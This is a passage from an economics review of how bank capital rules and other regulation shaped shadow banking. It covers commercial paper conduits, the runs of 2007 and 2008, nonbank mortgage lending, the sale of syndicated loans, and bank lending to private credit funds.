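US banks also had to satisfy a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, so a conduit on the balance sheet still counted in full. Most large sponsors kept their conduits off the balance sheet. The accounting test depended on who bore most of the expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the loss if it happened. If a conduit had a 0.2% chance of losing half its value, the expected loss on $100 was ten cents. The bank could sell an outside investor a note that absorbed the first ten cents of losses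 and leave the whole conduit off its books, even though the bank would bear nearly all of a serious loss. According to Acharya and colleagues, Citibank restructured two large conduits this way in 2003 and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of paper outstanding, slightly more than the group's $91 billion of core capital.

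### How much of the growth did capital rules cause?

Asset-backed commercial paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Acharya and colleagues argue that saving capital was an important motive, and cite timing as part of their evidence. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing again in late 2004, after the agencies' decision. Chen dates the pause from mid-2002. The US housing boom also took off in these years, so the timing is weak evidence on its own. A comparison between sponsors is more persuasive. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, while finance firms and mortgage lenders, which faced lighter capital rules, did not increase their use of these guarantees.

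Acharya and colleagues also followed 126 large US and European banks from 2000 to 2006. On average, a bank's liquidity-guaranteed paper equaled 25% of its equity. Banks with less equity relative to total assets used conduits more. If a bank's ratio of equity to total assets was 2.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, its guaranteed paper as a share of equity was about 10 percentage points lower. The link nearly disappeared when the researchers used the official risk-weighted ratio instead, as one would expect if banks were using conduits to keep that ratio up.

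As a check, credit guarantees, which saved no capital, were also examined and showed no link with a bank's equity. The test is sensible but has limited statistical power, because banks gave so few credit guarantees, less than 2% of equity on average, that a proportionally similar link would have been hard to detect.

Chen, however, found that US banking groups that used the exemption had core capital ratios 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points higher than otherwise similar groups, even after adjusting for the assets that the exemption left out. Both studies may be right, because a bank can have a good risk-weighted ratio and little equity for its size. But conduits were evidently not just a last resort for weak banks. Chen thinks shareholders pressed sponsors to hold extra capital, because sponsors' share prices fell when their conduits' paper became shorter-term and therefore riskier for the bank.

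Regulators in Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on their own books, and Acharya and colleagues found that Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. This is what one would predict if banks elsewhere sponsored conduits mainly to reduce their capital requirements, though the two countries may differ from the rest of Europe in other ways.

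Acharya and colleagues also calculated whether conduits would have been profitable if banks had held full capital against them. They assumed that shareholders want a return five percentage points above the risk-free interest rate, so the $8 of equity required for each $100 of assets costs an extra 40 cents a year. Two banks that reported their conduit income earned about 10 cents a year on each $100, so such a conduit would have lost about 30 cents.

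This result depends heavily on the assumed 100% risk weight. At the 20% weight that US regulators gave to top-rated securities, full capital is $1.60 and its extra cost is only 8 cents, so a conduit that earns 10 cents still makes a small profit. The capital saving was probably decisive for conduits that held ordinary business loans, but it may not have been for US banks' holdings of top-rated securities.

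Banks gained little from the loophole. *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements* (Manela, 2016) describes an estimate that Manela made with Roni Kisin. They reasoned that a bank would pay for the loophole only up to the value of the capital it saved, and they measured the loophole's price by how much more interest asset-backed paper paid than other financial companies' paper. By this estimate, one more percentage point of required capital would have cost the 18 US sponsors about $220 million a year in total, or 0.4% of annual profit for the average sponsor. Either capital was cheap for these banks, or they could avoid the requirement so easily that it hardly affected them. Either way, a saving of this size was enough to attract hundreds of billions of dollars, much as Kashyap and colleagues would expect.

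### Demand for safe assets and other causes

Investors' strong demand for asset-backed paper, which capital rules do not explain, may have come from companies and institutions with growing amounts of cash. They had too much for insured deposits to cover and wanted something nearly as safe as money. Sunderam tested this explanation with weekly data from July 2001 to June 2007. When demand for money-like assets rises, investors bid up Treasury bills most of all, so the yield gap between asset-backed paper and bills should widen. If conduits respond to that demand, they should issue more paper when the gap is wide and when the government is issuing fewer bills. Sunderam found both patterns, and the extra paper was mostly short-term.

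The weekly effects were small, with a typical increase in the gap predicting 0.25% more paper. But if these effects are extended over several years, rising demand could explain up to about half of the market's growth before the crisis. Sunderam attaches many caveats to this extrapolation, because a response to one week's payrolls may differ from a response to a lasting change, and does not rule out regulatory arbitrage as another important cause.

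About a quarter of asset-backed commercial paper in January 2007 came from conduits whose sponsors were not commercial banks, so banks' wish to save capital can't directly explain those conduits. In the 2010 version of their study, Acharya and colleagues also acknowledged that bank managers may have misjudged the risk, or taken it because they expected the government to rescue them.

Other capital rules affected the supply of securities that conduits could buy. Miller (2023) points to a US rule that lowered the capital banks needed to hold the highest-rated slices of securities built from other asset-backed securities, which made those slices more attractive. In this case a looser requirement encouraged securitization, whereas the simple account of shadow banking attributes its growth to stricter ones.

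Demand for safe assets and the capital saving probably reinforced each other. Money market funds needed somewhere to invest their cash, and banks could supply commercial paper cheaply because a guarantee required so little capital. Demand alone does not explain why commercial banks relied on the one strong guarantee that saved capital, or why Spanish and Portuguese banks stayed out of the market. There is good evidence that capital rules shaped the conduits, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much smaller the market would have been without the exemption.

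### The run of August 2007

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their US mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper went from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points above the rate at which banks lend to one another. Investors stopped renewing paper as it fell due, and those who stayed lent for shorter periods. By December the amount outstanding had dropped from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

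Acharya and colleagues used the run to test whether the conduits had moved risk away from banks. Conduits with liquidity guarantees kept their lenders about as well as those with credit guarantees, so investors seem to have regarded the two as equally safe. Conduits that relied on extendible notes or were structured investment vehicles lost roughly half their commercial paper relative to those two groups.

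Only 2.5% of the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of that had a credit or liquidity guarantee. Sponsors took nearly all the losses, which the researchers estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion. They had no data on actual losses for most conduits, so they assumed that the assets lost 5% of their value for the low estimate and 15% for the high one. The range covers all types of sponsors, with conduits sponsored by commercial banks accounting for about $52 billion to $154 billion.

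Share prices are consistent with this. Over the three days around August 9, the share price of a bank whose conduits had paper equal to its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a bank with no conduits. There had been no such relationship from January to July.

The guarantees were ruinous for some banks. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $1.3 billion of core capital and had sponsored conduits with $12.5 billion of commercial paper. An 8% capital requirement on that paper would have tied up $1 billion, leaving $300 million for the rest of the bank's business. The bank could not honor its guarantees and needed a rescue on August 17, eight days after the run began. A full capital requirement would not have covered every possible loss, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, but it would probably have kept a bank like this from sponsoring such large conduits.

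### The run of September 2008

Money market funds, the lenders that ran in 2007, faced a run by their own investors a year later. The Reserve Primary Fund, founded in 1972, owned commercial paper issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. The next day the fund, which had $65 billion of assets, announced that its shares were worth $0.97 instead of $1.00, according to the New York Fed's *Money Market Funds and Systemic Risk* (2012).

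The fixed price gave investors a reason to run even when a fund had lost only three cents a share. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and $97 of assets. If investors redeem half the shares at $1.00 before the fund changes its price, $47 remains for the other 50 shares, or 94 cents each. Because the investors who left early avoided the loss, the rest lose six cents a share instead of three.

The run spread to other prime funds, which buy company and bank debt as well as government debt, and investors withdrew more than $400 billion. Institutional prime funds, which serve professional investors, lost over 25% of their assets and retail ones lost 7%, according to the ICI, the fund industry's trade association. *Once Burned, Twice Shy* (Strahan and Tanyeri, 2015) finds that in 27 funds, withdrawals so far exceeded incoming cash that managers had to sell assets. They sold the safest and most liquid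 assets first, which left the remaining investors with a riskier fund.

The conduit exemption did not cause the Reserve Primary Fund's loss, because Lehman was not a commercial bank and its paper did not come from a bank's conduit. Money market funds were vulnerable to runs whatever they bought, and the SEC has revised their rules several times since. But the funds owned a lot of conduit paper in 2008, and the Federal Reserve lent to banks so that the banks could buy it from the funds. Taxpayers also guaranteed $2.7 trillion of money market fund shares. In *Broken bucks*, Wilson (2020) found that funds that had benefited from the Federal Reserve's program were significantly more likely to need a bailout from taxpayers or from the companies that ran them.

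## How much did capital rules shift mortgages and corporate loans after 2008?

Nonbank lenders' share of new US mortgages rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015, and their share of large company loans had been rising since the 1990s. Most of these lenders were independent of banks, unlike the conduits, so when a bank lost business to them, it usually lost the risk too. There is good evidence that pressure on banks caused part of the shift. Capital rules alone seem to have had a smaller effect, because banks also faced lawsuits, stricter supervision and new online competitors in the same years.

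### Mortgages and the retreat of banks

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, used federal data that cover the vast majority of US mortgage applications. They counted lenders that did not take deposits as shadow banks. Shadow banks gained most in loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which helps people with low incomes or weak credit to borrow. Their share of those loans rose from about 45% to 75%. Across the whole mortgage market, most of shadow banks' growth came after 2011.

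Nonbanks already had roughly 30% of the market before the crisis, from 2004 to 2006. They sold many of their loans to private securitization vehicles, and when that securitization market closed in 2007, many of them went bankrupt or sold themselves to banks. Among the 50 largest lenders, the nonbank share fell to about 15%. Some of the later growth therefore regained share that nonbanks had lost.

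Meanwhile, four things made mortgage lending harder for banks:

- Banks had to rebuild their capital. Their average core capital ratio rose by about 5 percentage points between 2008 and 2015, or by 4 points if large banks count for more.
- Basel III became stricter about mortgage servicing rights. The owner of such a right collects a borrower's payments for a fee, on a loan that usually belongs to someone else. The new rules raised the risk weight on these rights and limited how much of their value could count toward a bank's capital.
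- Banks paid large settlements over mortgages from before and during the crisis. They were the targets of 98% of the lawsuits in the study. Most of the lenders that had survived the crisis were banks, and nonbanks also attracted fewer claims because they mainly made loans and did not go on to hold or service them.
- The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency, closed in 2011, and stricter agencies took over its banks.

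### Comparing counties

Buchak and colleagues compared counties because national figures combine the effects of these changes with those of everything else that happened after 2008. They measured each county's exposure by averaging the increases in its banks' capital ratios, weighting each bank by its share of the county's mortgages in 2008. For example, if one bank made 70% of a county's mortgages and later raised its capital ratio by 5 points, while another made 30% and raised its ratio by 1 point, the county's exposure is (0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × 1), or 3.8 points. If pressure on banks to raise capital helped nonbanks, nonbanks should have grown more in counties with higher exposure.

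On all four measures, nonbanks gained more in counties with higher exposure. The table shows how much more they gained from 2008 to 2015 in a county whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between counties.

| Pressure on banks | Extra gain in nonbanks' market share, percentage points | Extra growth in nonbank lending, % of all 2008 lending |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in capital ratios | 3.4 | 3.4 |
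| Reliance on servicing rights | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Lawsuit settlements | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Share of lending under the lenient regulator | 1.2 | 5.2 |

These differences are substantial, given that the average county's nonbank share rose by about 20 points. Nonbanks also made more loans in the exposed counties (second column of figures), so they did not gain share merely because banks shrank. Two of the changes coincided with jumps in nonbanks' share. The share jumped in counties with many servicing rights in 2013, the year the Federal Reserve finalized the rule. In 2011, the year the lenient regulator closed, it jumped in counties that had depended on that regulator.

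The result for capital ratios is harder to interpret, since a bank might build up capital simply because it sees few good loans to make. As a check, the researchers looked only at the part of the increase in capital they could predict from the capital banks had lost between 2006 and 2008. Nonbanks still gained more where banks had more to rebuild. But banks with heavy losses would have had to rebuild some of their capital even under the old rules, so this test can't fully separate the effect of the new requirements from that of the crisis.

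A comparison of counties also misses anything that affected all of them equally. The four effects can't simply be added up, because the same bank might have both faced lawsuits and owned a lot of servicing rights.

### Splitting the growth between regulation and technology

To explain the national rise, Buchak and colleagues built a model of lending by banks, ordinary nonbanks and "fintech" nonbanks, which handle nearly the whole application online. Fintech lenders, the largest of which was Quicken Loans, increased their share of all mortgages from about 3% in 2007 to 12% in 2015.

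Borrowers in the model like low interest rates and good service. The market share of a typical bank relative to a typical ordinary nonbank is

bank share ÷ nonbank share = γ × exp[(qB − qN) − α × (rB − rN)]

where *q* is the quality of service, *r* is the interest rate and *α* measures how much borrowers care about rates. The remaining term, *γ*, stands for regulation. It is the fraction of willing borrowers to whom the bank is able to lend, and the researchers set it to 1 in 2008.

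The researchers could observe market shares and interest rates but not *γ*, so they calculated it from the rest of the equation. Suppose banks and ordinary nonbanks always charge the same rate, the quality gap between them stays the same, and a typical bank's share fell from 1.5 times a typical nonbank's in 2008 to 0.9 times by 2015. Then *γ* must have fallen to 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 0.6. In the model, this would mean that regulation stopped banks from making 40% of the loans they could otherwise have made.

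The model represents technology as the quality of fintech lenders' service. These lenders face the same rules as other nonbanks, yet they gained market share while charging more, so the model attributes their gain to better service. The researchers then reran the model for 2008 to 2015 with only one of the two forces.

| What changes after 2008 | Ordinary nonbanks, percentage points | Fintech lenders | All nonbanks |
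|---|---|---|---|
| Neither regulation nor technology | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Regulation only | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Technology only | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Actual change | about 11 | about 9 | about 20 |

Regulation accounts for 12 of the 20 points, or about 60%, and technology for 6, or about 30%. The model leaves 2 points unexplained.

This split assumes that regulation caused every unexplained loss of bank market share. If banks avoided riskier borrowers because managers had become more cautious after the crisis, *γ* would fall just as it would under a stricter rule. The model also holds the quality gap between banks and ordinary nonbanks at its 2008 level, so if ordinary nonbanks improved their service, it would attribute their gains to regulation too. There is some reason to suspect they did improve, because standard measures such as credit scores explained less and less of the rates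 they charged, and the researchers suggest these lenders may have been adopting more sophisticated pricing methods.

The researchers estimate that the burden on banks eased slightly until 2010 and became much heavier only after 2011, when the new rules and lawsuits arrived. This timing is evidence against another concern, that starting the analysis in 2008, just after many nonbanks had collapsed, exaggerates the role of regulation by including their recovery.

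The 60% estimate, even if correct, combines the effect of capital rules with the effects of lawsuits, supervision and liquidity rules. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same four economists, modeled capital requirements separately and concluded that the other burdens had moved more lending to nonbanks. Banks earned good profits after the crisis and built up capital, which offset some of the increase in requirements, but they kept losing market share.

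Interest rates also give some reason to doubt that higher capital costs were the main cause of the shift to nonbanks. On similar loans in the same zip code and quarter, ordinary nonbanks charged only about 0.03 percentage points less than banks, and fintech lenders charged 0.13 points more. If capital costs had been the main cause, one might expect nonbanks to have undercut banks by more. Similar rates don't rule out a cost gap, though, since a bank that can't profitably match the market rate may make fewer loans instead.

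### The role of government guarantees

Nonbanks have no deposits to fund thirty-year mortgages, but in the United States they have little need to keep the loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, buy mortgages that meet their standards, turn them into bonds and guarantee the payments to investors. Ginnie Mae, a government-owned corporation, guarantees bonds backed by FHA loans and other federally insured mortgages.

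Suppose a nonbank lends $300,000 to a home buyer. It gets most of the cash from a warehouse line, which is short-term credit secured by the new mortgage and provided by a bank or other lender. About 40 days later it sells the mortgage to Fannie Mae, repays the warehouse lender and starts again. It can reuse the credit about nine times a year, so a $10 million line supports roughly $90 million of mortgages annually. The nonbank needs very little equity for each loan because it owns the loan so briefly.

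Nonbanks kept at most 7.5% of the mortgages they made, according to Buchak and colleagues' 2017 paper. The true figure may be close to zero, because the data count a loan as kept if the lender sells it in the following calendar year. Banks kept 30% to 50% of theirs. By 2015, nonbanks were selling nearly half their loans to the government-backed buyers, up from 30% in 2007, and nearly 80% of fintech lenders' loans had some form of government guarantee.

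Before 2008, conduits could borrow cheaply because banks guaranteed their commercial paper. Nonbank mortgage lenders can sell their loans easily because the government takes on the risk of default. Their growth is therefore a poor example of business leaving the state's protection. Banks also benefit from a public guarantee, since deposit insurance gives them cheap funding. Buchak and colleagues warn against concluding that the shift was harmful, and point out that it may even be safer for firms without insured deposits to make mortgages.

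Federal guarantees covered a larger share of mortgages as private securitization shrank. *Nonbank Mortgage Companies* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, estimates that federally backed securities contained about 40% of outstanding home loans by value just before the crisis and about 65%, or $9.3 trillion, in 2024. The share in private mortgage securities fell from about 20% to 3%.

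The guarantee protects bond investors but not the nonbank. A nonbank that services loans for Ginnie Mae bonds must keep paying investors when borrowers stop paying, and its warehouse lenders may cut its credit at the same time. In 2022, a nonbank specializing in reverse mortgages failed, and Ginnie Mae had to take over its $21 billion portfolio. Nonbank mortgage companies generally have no federal regulator responsible for their overall financial soundness, according to GAO. State regulators supervise them, and Ginnie Mae, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set financial requirements for the firms they deal with.

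### Which mortgages nonbanks could not take over

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee mortgages only up to a size limit, which was $417,000 in most of the country in 2007 and about $424,000 in 2017. Larger mortgages, called jumbo loans, don't have this guarantee and have been difficult to sell since 2007. If access to guarantees explains where nonbanks grew, they should have grown little in jumbo lending.

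Buchak and colleagues found in their 2022 paper that banks' share of mortgages within the conforming loan limit fell from just under 70% in 2007 to about 40% in 2016, while their share of jumbo loans, which exceed the limit, stayed between 80% and 95%. Lenders kept about 20% of loans just below the limit and almost 80% of those just above it. Banks' market share was about 55% just below the limit and 80% just above it. Wealthy borrowers may prefer banks for other reasons, but that preference should grow gradually with loan size rather than jump at an official cutoff.

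Well-capitalized banks also had a larger share just above the limit than just below it, compared with weaker banks under the same rules. This suggests that the ability to keep a loan matters apart from any difference in regulation between banks and nonbanks.

A bank short of capital can also keep making mortgages but sell them. This reduces the capital it needs even if it replaces them with bonds guaranteed by Fannie Mae, because the bonds have a risk weight of 20% and the mortgages 50%. When capital was scarce in the crisis, jumbo loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae to buy, fell from 30% to 10% of banks' mortgage lending. They had risen to over 45% by 2017.

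The researchers used their later model to simulate an increase in the capital requirement from 6% to 9%. Mortgages that banks make and keep fall by 88%, but banks' total mortgage lending falls by only 25% because they sell many more of their loans. Total mortgage lending, including by nonbanks, falls by only 10% because nonbanks replace part of the lending that banks give up. The exact figures are uncertain because the simulation assumes that no banks enter or leave the market. Still, it suggests that stricter capital rules can greatly reduce the mortgages banks own while banks remain large mortgage lenders, provided they can sell their loans. The researchers expect that the same rule would reduce lending much more in Britain, which has no comparable market for selling mortgages.

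### The nonbank share today

Nonbanks' share of new US mortgages has continued to grow since 2015. Ivey (2025), in *Large Lenders, Nonbanks Increase Market Share in 1Q*, put it at 65.2% in 2024 and 66.4% in the first quarter of 2025. MBA Newslink's *The Mortgage Market Is Growing. Don't Confuse That With Recovery*, which counts the number of loans made by independent mortgage banks, gives a lower share of 57.8% for 2025, up from 55.9% in 2024.

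Nonbanks' share of mortgage lending is higher where the government provides a guarantee. According to GAO, nonbanks made 76% of the loans in federally backed securities in 2024, up from 51% in 2014. For Ginnie Mae securities alone, their share was 87%. Their share of FHA lending reached 90% in 2025, according to a trade group's report described by HousingWire.

Buchak and colleagues' 60% estimate only covers years through 2015, so it shouldn't be applied to this later growth. Experts GAO interviewed did not expect banks to regain their dominance. They also noted that banks' share was unusually high just after the crisis, so comparisons with those years make the later decline look larger.

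### Company loans before and after Basel III

Nonbanks that lend to companies usually keep the loans and get no government guarantee for them. A large company often borrows through a syndicated loan, which several lenders share and can later sell in pieces. US regulators keep a confidential register of such loans above $20 million that records who owns each piece each year. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) used the register's data from 1993 to 2014.

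Nonbanks' share of syndicated term loans, which pay out a fixed sum at the start, rose from about 20% to 70% over those years. It rose fastest between 2002 and 2006, well before Basel III. By 2002, the largest nonbank investors were collateralized loan obligations, securitization vehicles that buy company loans. Credit lines, which a company can draw on when it needs cash, stayed mostly with banks.

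Banks with little capital may have worse borrowers, which would give them another reason to sell loans. To account for this, the researchers compared banks that owned pieces of the same loan in the same year. If two banks have lent to an airline that gets into trouble, both have the same bad news about the borrower. If the bank with less capital is more likely to sell its piece, the difference must be due to something about the bank.

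A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower was about 0.16 percentage points more likely to sell some of its share of a loan during the year. For loans that examiners had criticized, which tend to require more capital, the difference was 0.5 points. Credit lines showed no significant effect, as one would expect if nonbanks rarely want to buy them. The effect on sales is consistent but small, given that banks reduced their holdings in 37% of all cases in the register.

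The researchers also found that when the average capital ratio of a loan's banks was one standard deviation (2.1 percentage points) lower, nonbanks' share of the loan was 3.25 percentage points higher. That is about a seventh of the average nonbank share, 23.1%. This estimate compares different loans, so it is more vulnerable to hidden differences between borrowers than the comparison within one loan.

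This estimate also leaves most of the long rise in nonbank lending unexplained. If the nonbank share rises 3.25 points for every 2.1-point fall in banks' capital ratios, those ratios would have had to fall by more than 30 points to account for a 50-point rise. Giving more weight to the banks with the largest pieces of loans makes the estimate nearly three times as large, but ratios would still have had to fall by more than 11 points, and banks with below-average capital started with ratios of only about 10%. This is a crude extrapolation, but it makes capital pressure an unlikely main cause.

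### A surprise in the US rules

Bad management can leave a bank short of capital, and it could also affect how the bank trades loans. The researchers therefore looked for a change in capital that had nothing to do with company loans, and found one in the US version of Basel III.

The international agreement was public by the end of 2010, but the version US agencies proposed in June 2012 contained surprises, mostly about real estate and what counted as capital. Servicing rights, for instance, could count for no more than 10% of a bank's common equity, compared with 50% before. Under the proposal, some banks looked much shorter of capital than others that had similar ratios under the old rules. It cut the capital ratio by an average of 4.3 percentage points in the harder-hit half of banks and 2.0 points in the other half. The two groups' corporate loans were about equally likely to default.

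Over the next quarter, each additional percentage point of lost capital made a bank about 0.4 percentage points more likely to sell a piece of a given loan. This effect is fairly large, since banks sold all or part of only 2.5% of their pieces in that quarter. Banks with above-average holdings of mortgage servicing rights were also more likely to sell, so a rule about mortgages led them to sell company loans. Nonbanks' share grew more in loans whose banks had lost more capital.

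This is probably the best evidence that a capital rule by itself can move lending out of banks. It covers a single quarter after one announcement, so it can't show how much lending Basel III moved in the end.

### What happened to these loans in 2008

Irani and colleagues also examined whether borrowers suffered in the crisis if nonbanks had funded their loans. For loans outstanding at the end of 2006, they grouped the nonbank owners by how easily those owners could lose their own funding. They classed insurers and pension funds as stable, and securities dealers, hedge funds and other investment funds as unstable.

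By the end of 2008, 66% of the loans had left the register. A loan was 4.2 percentage points more likely to have left for each additional ten percentage points of it that unstable nonbanks had owned. Companies that relied on these lenders did not replace the lost credit with other syndicated loans. Among listed companies, a higher nonbank share was also associated with slower growth in total debt and employment, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Stable nonbanks had no such effect on the supply of credit.

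Prices followed a similar pattern. The researchers had market quotes for 116 loans, and these quotes averaged 8.8 percentage points lower in 2008 than in 2007. If a loan's nonbank share was one standard deviation (34 points) higher, its price fell by a further 1.7 points, about 19% of the average drop. The unstable owners again accounted for the effect. During 2008, stable nonbanks bought pieces of loans equal to 13.2% of their holdings and sold 6.5%, while unstable ones bought 9.2% and sold 9.9%.

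Borrowers and lenders were not matched at random, so hidden differences could explain some of this. The researchers looked for signs that nonbanks had chosen weaker companies and found none. They could not classify collateralized loan obligations, the largest nonbank owners, as stable or unstable, so the results leave out a major part of the market. Fragile funding was a problem for banks too. In earlier work, two of the researchers found that banks' dependence on short-term market funding had a somewhat larger effect on loan prices in the crisis.

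Irani and colleagues say they cannot conclude from their evidence whether nonbank lending was good or bad for society overall, because it may have had benefits they did not study. They looked for one benefit, better access to credit in the calm years from 2003 to 2006, and found no evidence of it. Private credit funds often lock in their investors' money for years, so they may not act in a crisis as hedge funds and dealers did in 2008.

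## Did capital rules cause the growth of private credit, and would relaxing them reverse it?

Private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies, often mid-sized ones owned by private equity firms. The US market had reached about $1.4 trillion by 2026. Supervisors probably contributed more to this growth, by discouraging banks from making risky company loans, than did the post-2008 bank capital rules to which officials often attribute it. The funds hold far more capital than banks relative to their lending, so they can't be winning business by funding loans with less of it. Risk weights also contributed, by making it more profitable for a bank to lend to a fund than to the companies the fund lends to. US regulators began loosening their rules in late 2025, and a year later there was little sign of company lending returning to banks.

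### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

Leveraged loans go to companies whose debt is well above the norm for their industry. In March 2013, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on how banks should manage these loans. The guidance didn't ban the loans or change how much capital banks needed for them, but examiners could criticize a bank's risk management. They commonly treated debt above six times a company's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) as a sign of a risky loan. A bank that wanted to lend to a company with $20 million of EBITDA and $140 million of debt could therefore expect questions from examiners, however much capital the bank had.

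Kim, Plosser and Santos (2017), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified it in November 2014 by publishing answers to common questions. Nonbanks then took over much of the leveraged lending. Their standards don't seem to have been laxer than banks', but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans. For example, a bank that gave up $100 million of leveraged loans might lend $60 million to the fund that made them instead. The researchers concluded that the guidance had reduced banks' leveraged lending, but they were less sure that it had reduced the risk these loans posed to the financial system.

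This is good evidence that regulation can move company loans out of banks. We can learn little from it about the effect of capital requirements, because the guidance did not change them.

### How much capital do private credit funds have?

*Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024, revised February 2026) calculates how much capital private credit funds would have under bank rules. It studies business development companies (BDCs), funds that must publish details of their loans and debts every quarter. At the end of 2024, 164 BDCs had $441 billion of assets, about a fifth of the private credit industry. The calculations cover 111 of them.

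Suppose a BDC has $88 million of loans, $9 million of shares in companies, $3 million of cash and $50 million of debt. It has also promised its borrowers another $12 million. Bank rules give the loans a weight of 100% and the shares 400%, and they count half of the promised money, so the BDC's risk-weighted assets are

(100% × 88) + (400% × 9) + (50% × 12) = $130 million

Investors have put in $50 million. The researchers subtract 2% of the loans as an allowance for expected losses, which leaves $48.2 million of capital and a ratio of 37%.

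The median BDC had a ratio of 36%, and the middle half had ratios between 30% and 42%. The median for large US banks was 13.0%. (A chart in the same draft gives medians of 43%, 30% and 48% for three types of BDC, which doesn't quite fit that range, but all of these figures are far above a bank's.)

The researchers also tested the BDCs with a version of the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which estimates large banks' losses in a severe recession. In this scenario, share prices fall by 45% and ordinary secured loans lose about 15% of their value over two years, or more in industries that recessions hit hardest. On average, the BDCs lost 16.6% of their assets and earned back 8.3%. Their capital ratios then averaged 30.4%, compared with 9.9% for banks in the Federal Reserve's 2024 tests. Only one BDC fell below 4.5%, the minimum for banks.

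Other private credit funds publish much less, so the researchers had to rely on a survey in which fund managers reported similar levels of debt. The test also doesn't show that funds would keep lending in a recession. Both the law and the banks that lend to BDCs limit how much they can borrow, so a BDC with plenty of capital might still have to cut back on lending.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of private credit's growth. If equity is expensive, a fund that is half equity should struggle to compete with a bank. At the 10% cost of equity used in the earlier loan example, the fund would have to charge at least 5% even if it paid no tax and borrowed at zero interest, while the bank broke even at 4.16% with 12% capital. If equity is cheap, as Modigliani and Miller's theory implies, stricter capital rules cost banks little. Capital costs could still favor funds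 if equity cost banks more than it cost funds. Taxes do raise banks' cost of equity modestly by comparison, because banks pay tax on their profits and private credit funds generally do not.

### Why a bank may prefer to lend to the fund

Chernenko and colleagues offer another explanation, which also involves capital rules. A bank that lends $100 to a mid-sized company must give the loan a 100% risk weight, so at a 10% capital requirement it needs $10 of capital. If it lends the $100 to a private credit fund instead, the risk weight is usually 20% and it needs only $2.

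The risk weight is lower because the bank has more protection against losses. The fund puts its company loans into a separate vehicle, and the bank typically lends the vehicle up to $65 for each $100 of good loans, so losses would have to exceed $35 before they reached the bank. Capital rules treat the bank's loan as the safest slice of a securitization.

In recent years, banks could earn about 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate on a company loan, fees included, and 2.65 points on a loan to a fund. But the loan to the fund requires much less capital, so it brings in $1.33 a year for each dollar of capital, compared with 65 cents for the company loan.

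This comparison leaves out losses, costs and tax. The paper calculates the return on capital as

return = (1 − t) ÷ k × [L − losses − running costs − (1 − k) × rD]

where, as before, *k* is the capital share, *t* the tax rate, *L* the loan rate and *rD* the bank's borrowing rate. The benchmark rate was 4.53% in late 2024, banks paid about 1.1 points more than that to borrow, and the assumed tax rate is 25%. The paper expects 4% of the companies to default each year and lenders to recover 60% of what those companies owe, for an annual loss of 1.6%. With a 10% requirement, the results for a $100 loan are:

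| | Loan to a company, $ | Loan to a fund, $ |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and fees | 11.03 | 7.18 |
| Expected losses | −1.60 | −0.01 |
| Running costs | −1.38 | −0.20 |
| Interest the bank pays | −5.07 | −5.52 |
| Profit before tax | 2.98 | 1.45 |
| Profit after tax | 2.24 | 1.09 |
| Capital | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| Return on capital | 22.4% | 54.4% |

The paper itself assumes that the bank needs 20% capital instead of 10%, because these risky company loans would lose so much in a stress test. The return is then 13.3% on the company loan and 29.3% on the loan to the fund. A bank would probably need less capital for loans to funds, and at 12% capital the return on those loans is 46.0%. If the leverage ratio is the tighter rule and requires $5 of capital for every $100 lent, the return on loans to funds falls to 24.3%.

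The loan to the fund still returns more under quite different assumptions about costs. Even if company loans cost the bank nothing to run, they would return only 18.5% with 20% capital. The fund loan's advantage comes from its risk weight. If both loans had a 100% risk weight and a 10% capital requirement, the loan to the fund would return about 14%, well below the company loan's 22.4%.

Regulation therefore still influences who makes the loan, because a bank needs less capital to lend to a fund than to lend to companies directly. For each $65 that the bank lends, the fund's investors put in at least $35, so the company loans have much more equity behind them than if the bank had made them itself. This differs from the usual account of regulatory arbitrage, in which a lender outside the rules replaces a bank because it needs less capital.

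A gap in returns this large should attract competitors. Chernenko and colleagues suggest that few banks have the relationships and expertise to lend to funds this way, so those that do can charge high rates. Alternatively, some of the 2.65 points may pay banks for supplying cash when funds suddenly draw on their credit lines in a crisis. The table leaves out this cost, so lending to funds may be less profitable than it looks.

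### Why banks run private credit funds of their own

Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan also manage private credit funds. They find the borrowers, arrange the loans and collect fees from the outside investors who put up the money. This is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid capital costs, because a bank could hold the same loans on its own balance sheet and fund them with less capital and cheaper debt than a fund uses.

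In Chernenko and colleagues' model, a bank does better to manage a fund if making the loans itself would raise its annual running costs by more than

(1 − k) × Δ − r × t × k ÷ (1 − t)

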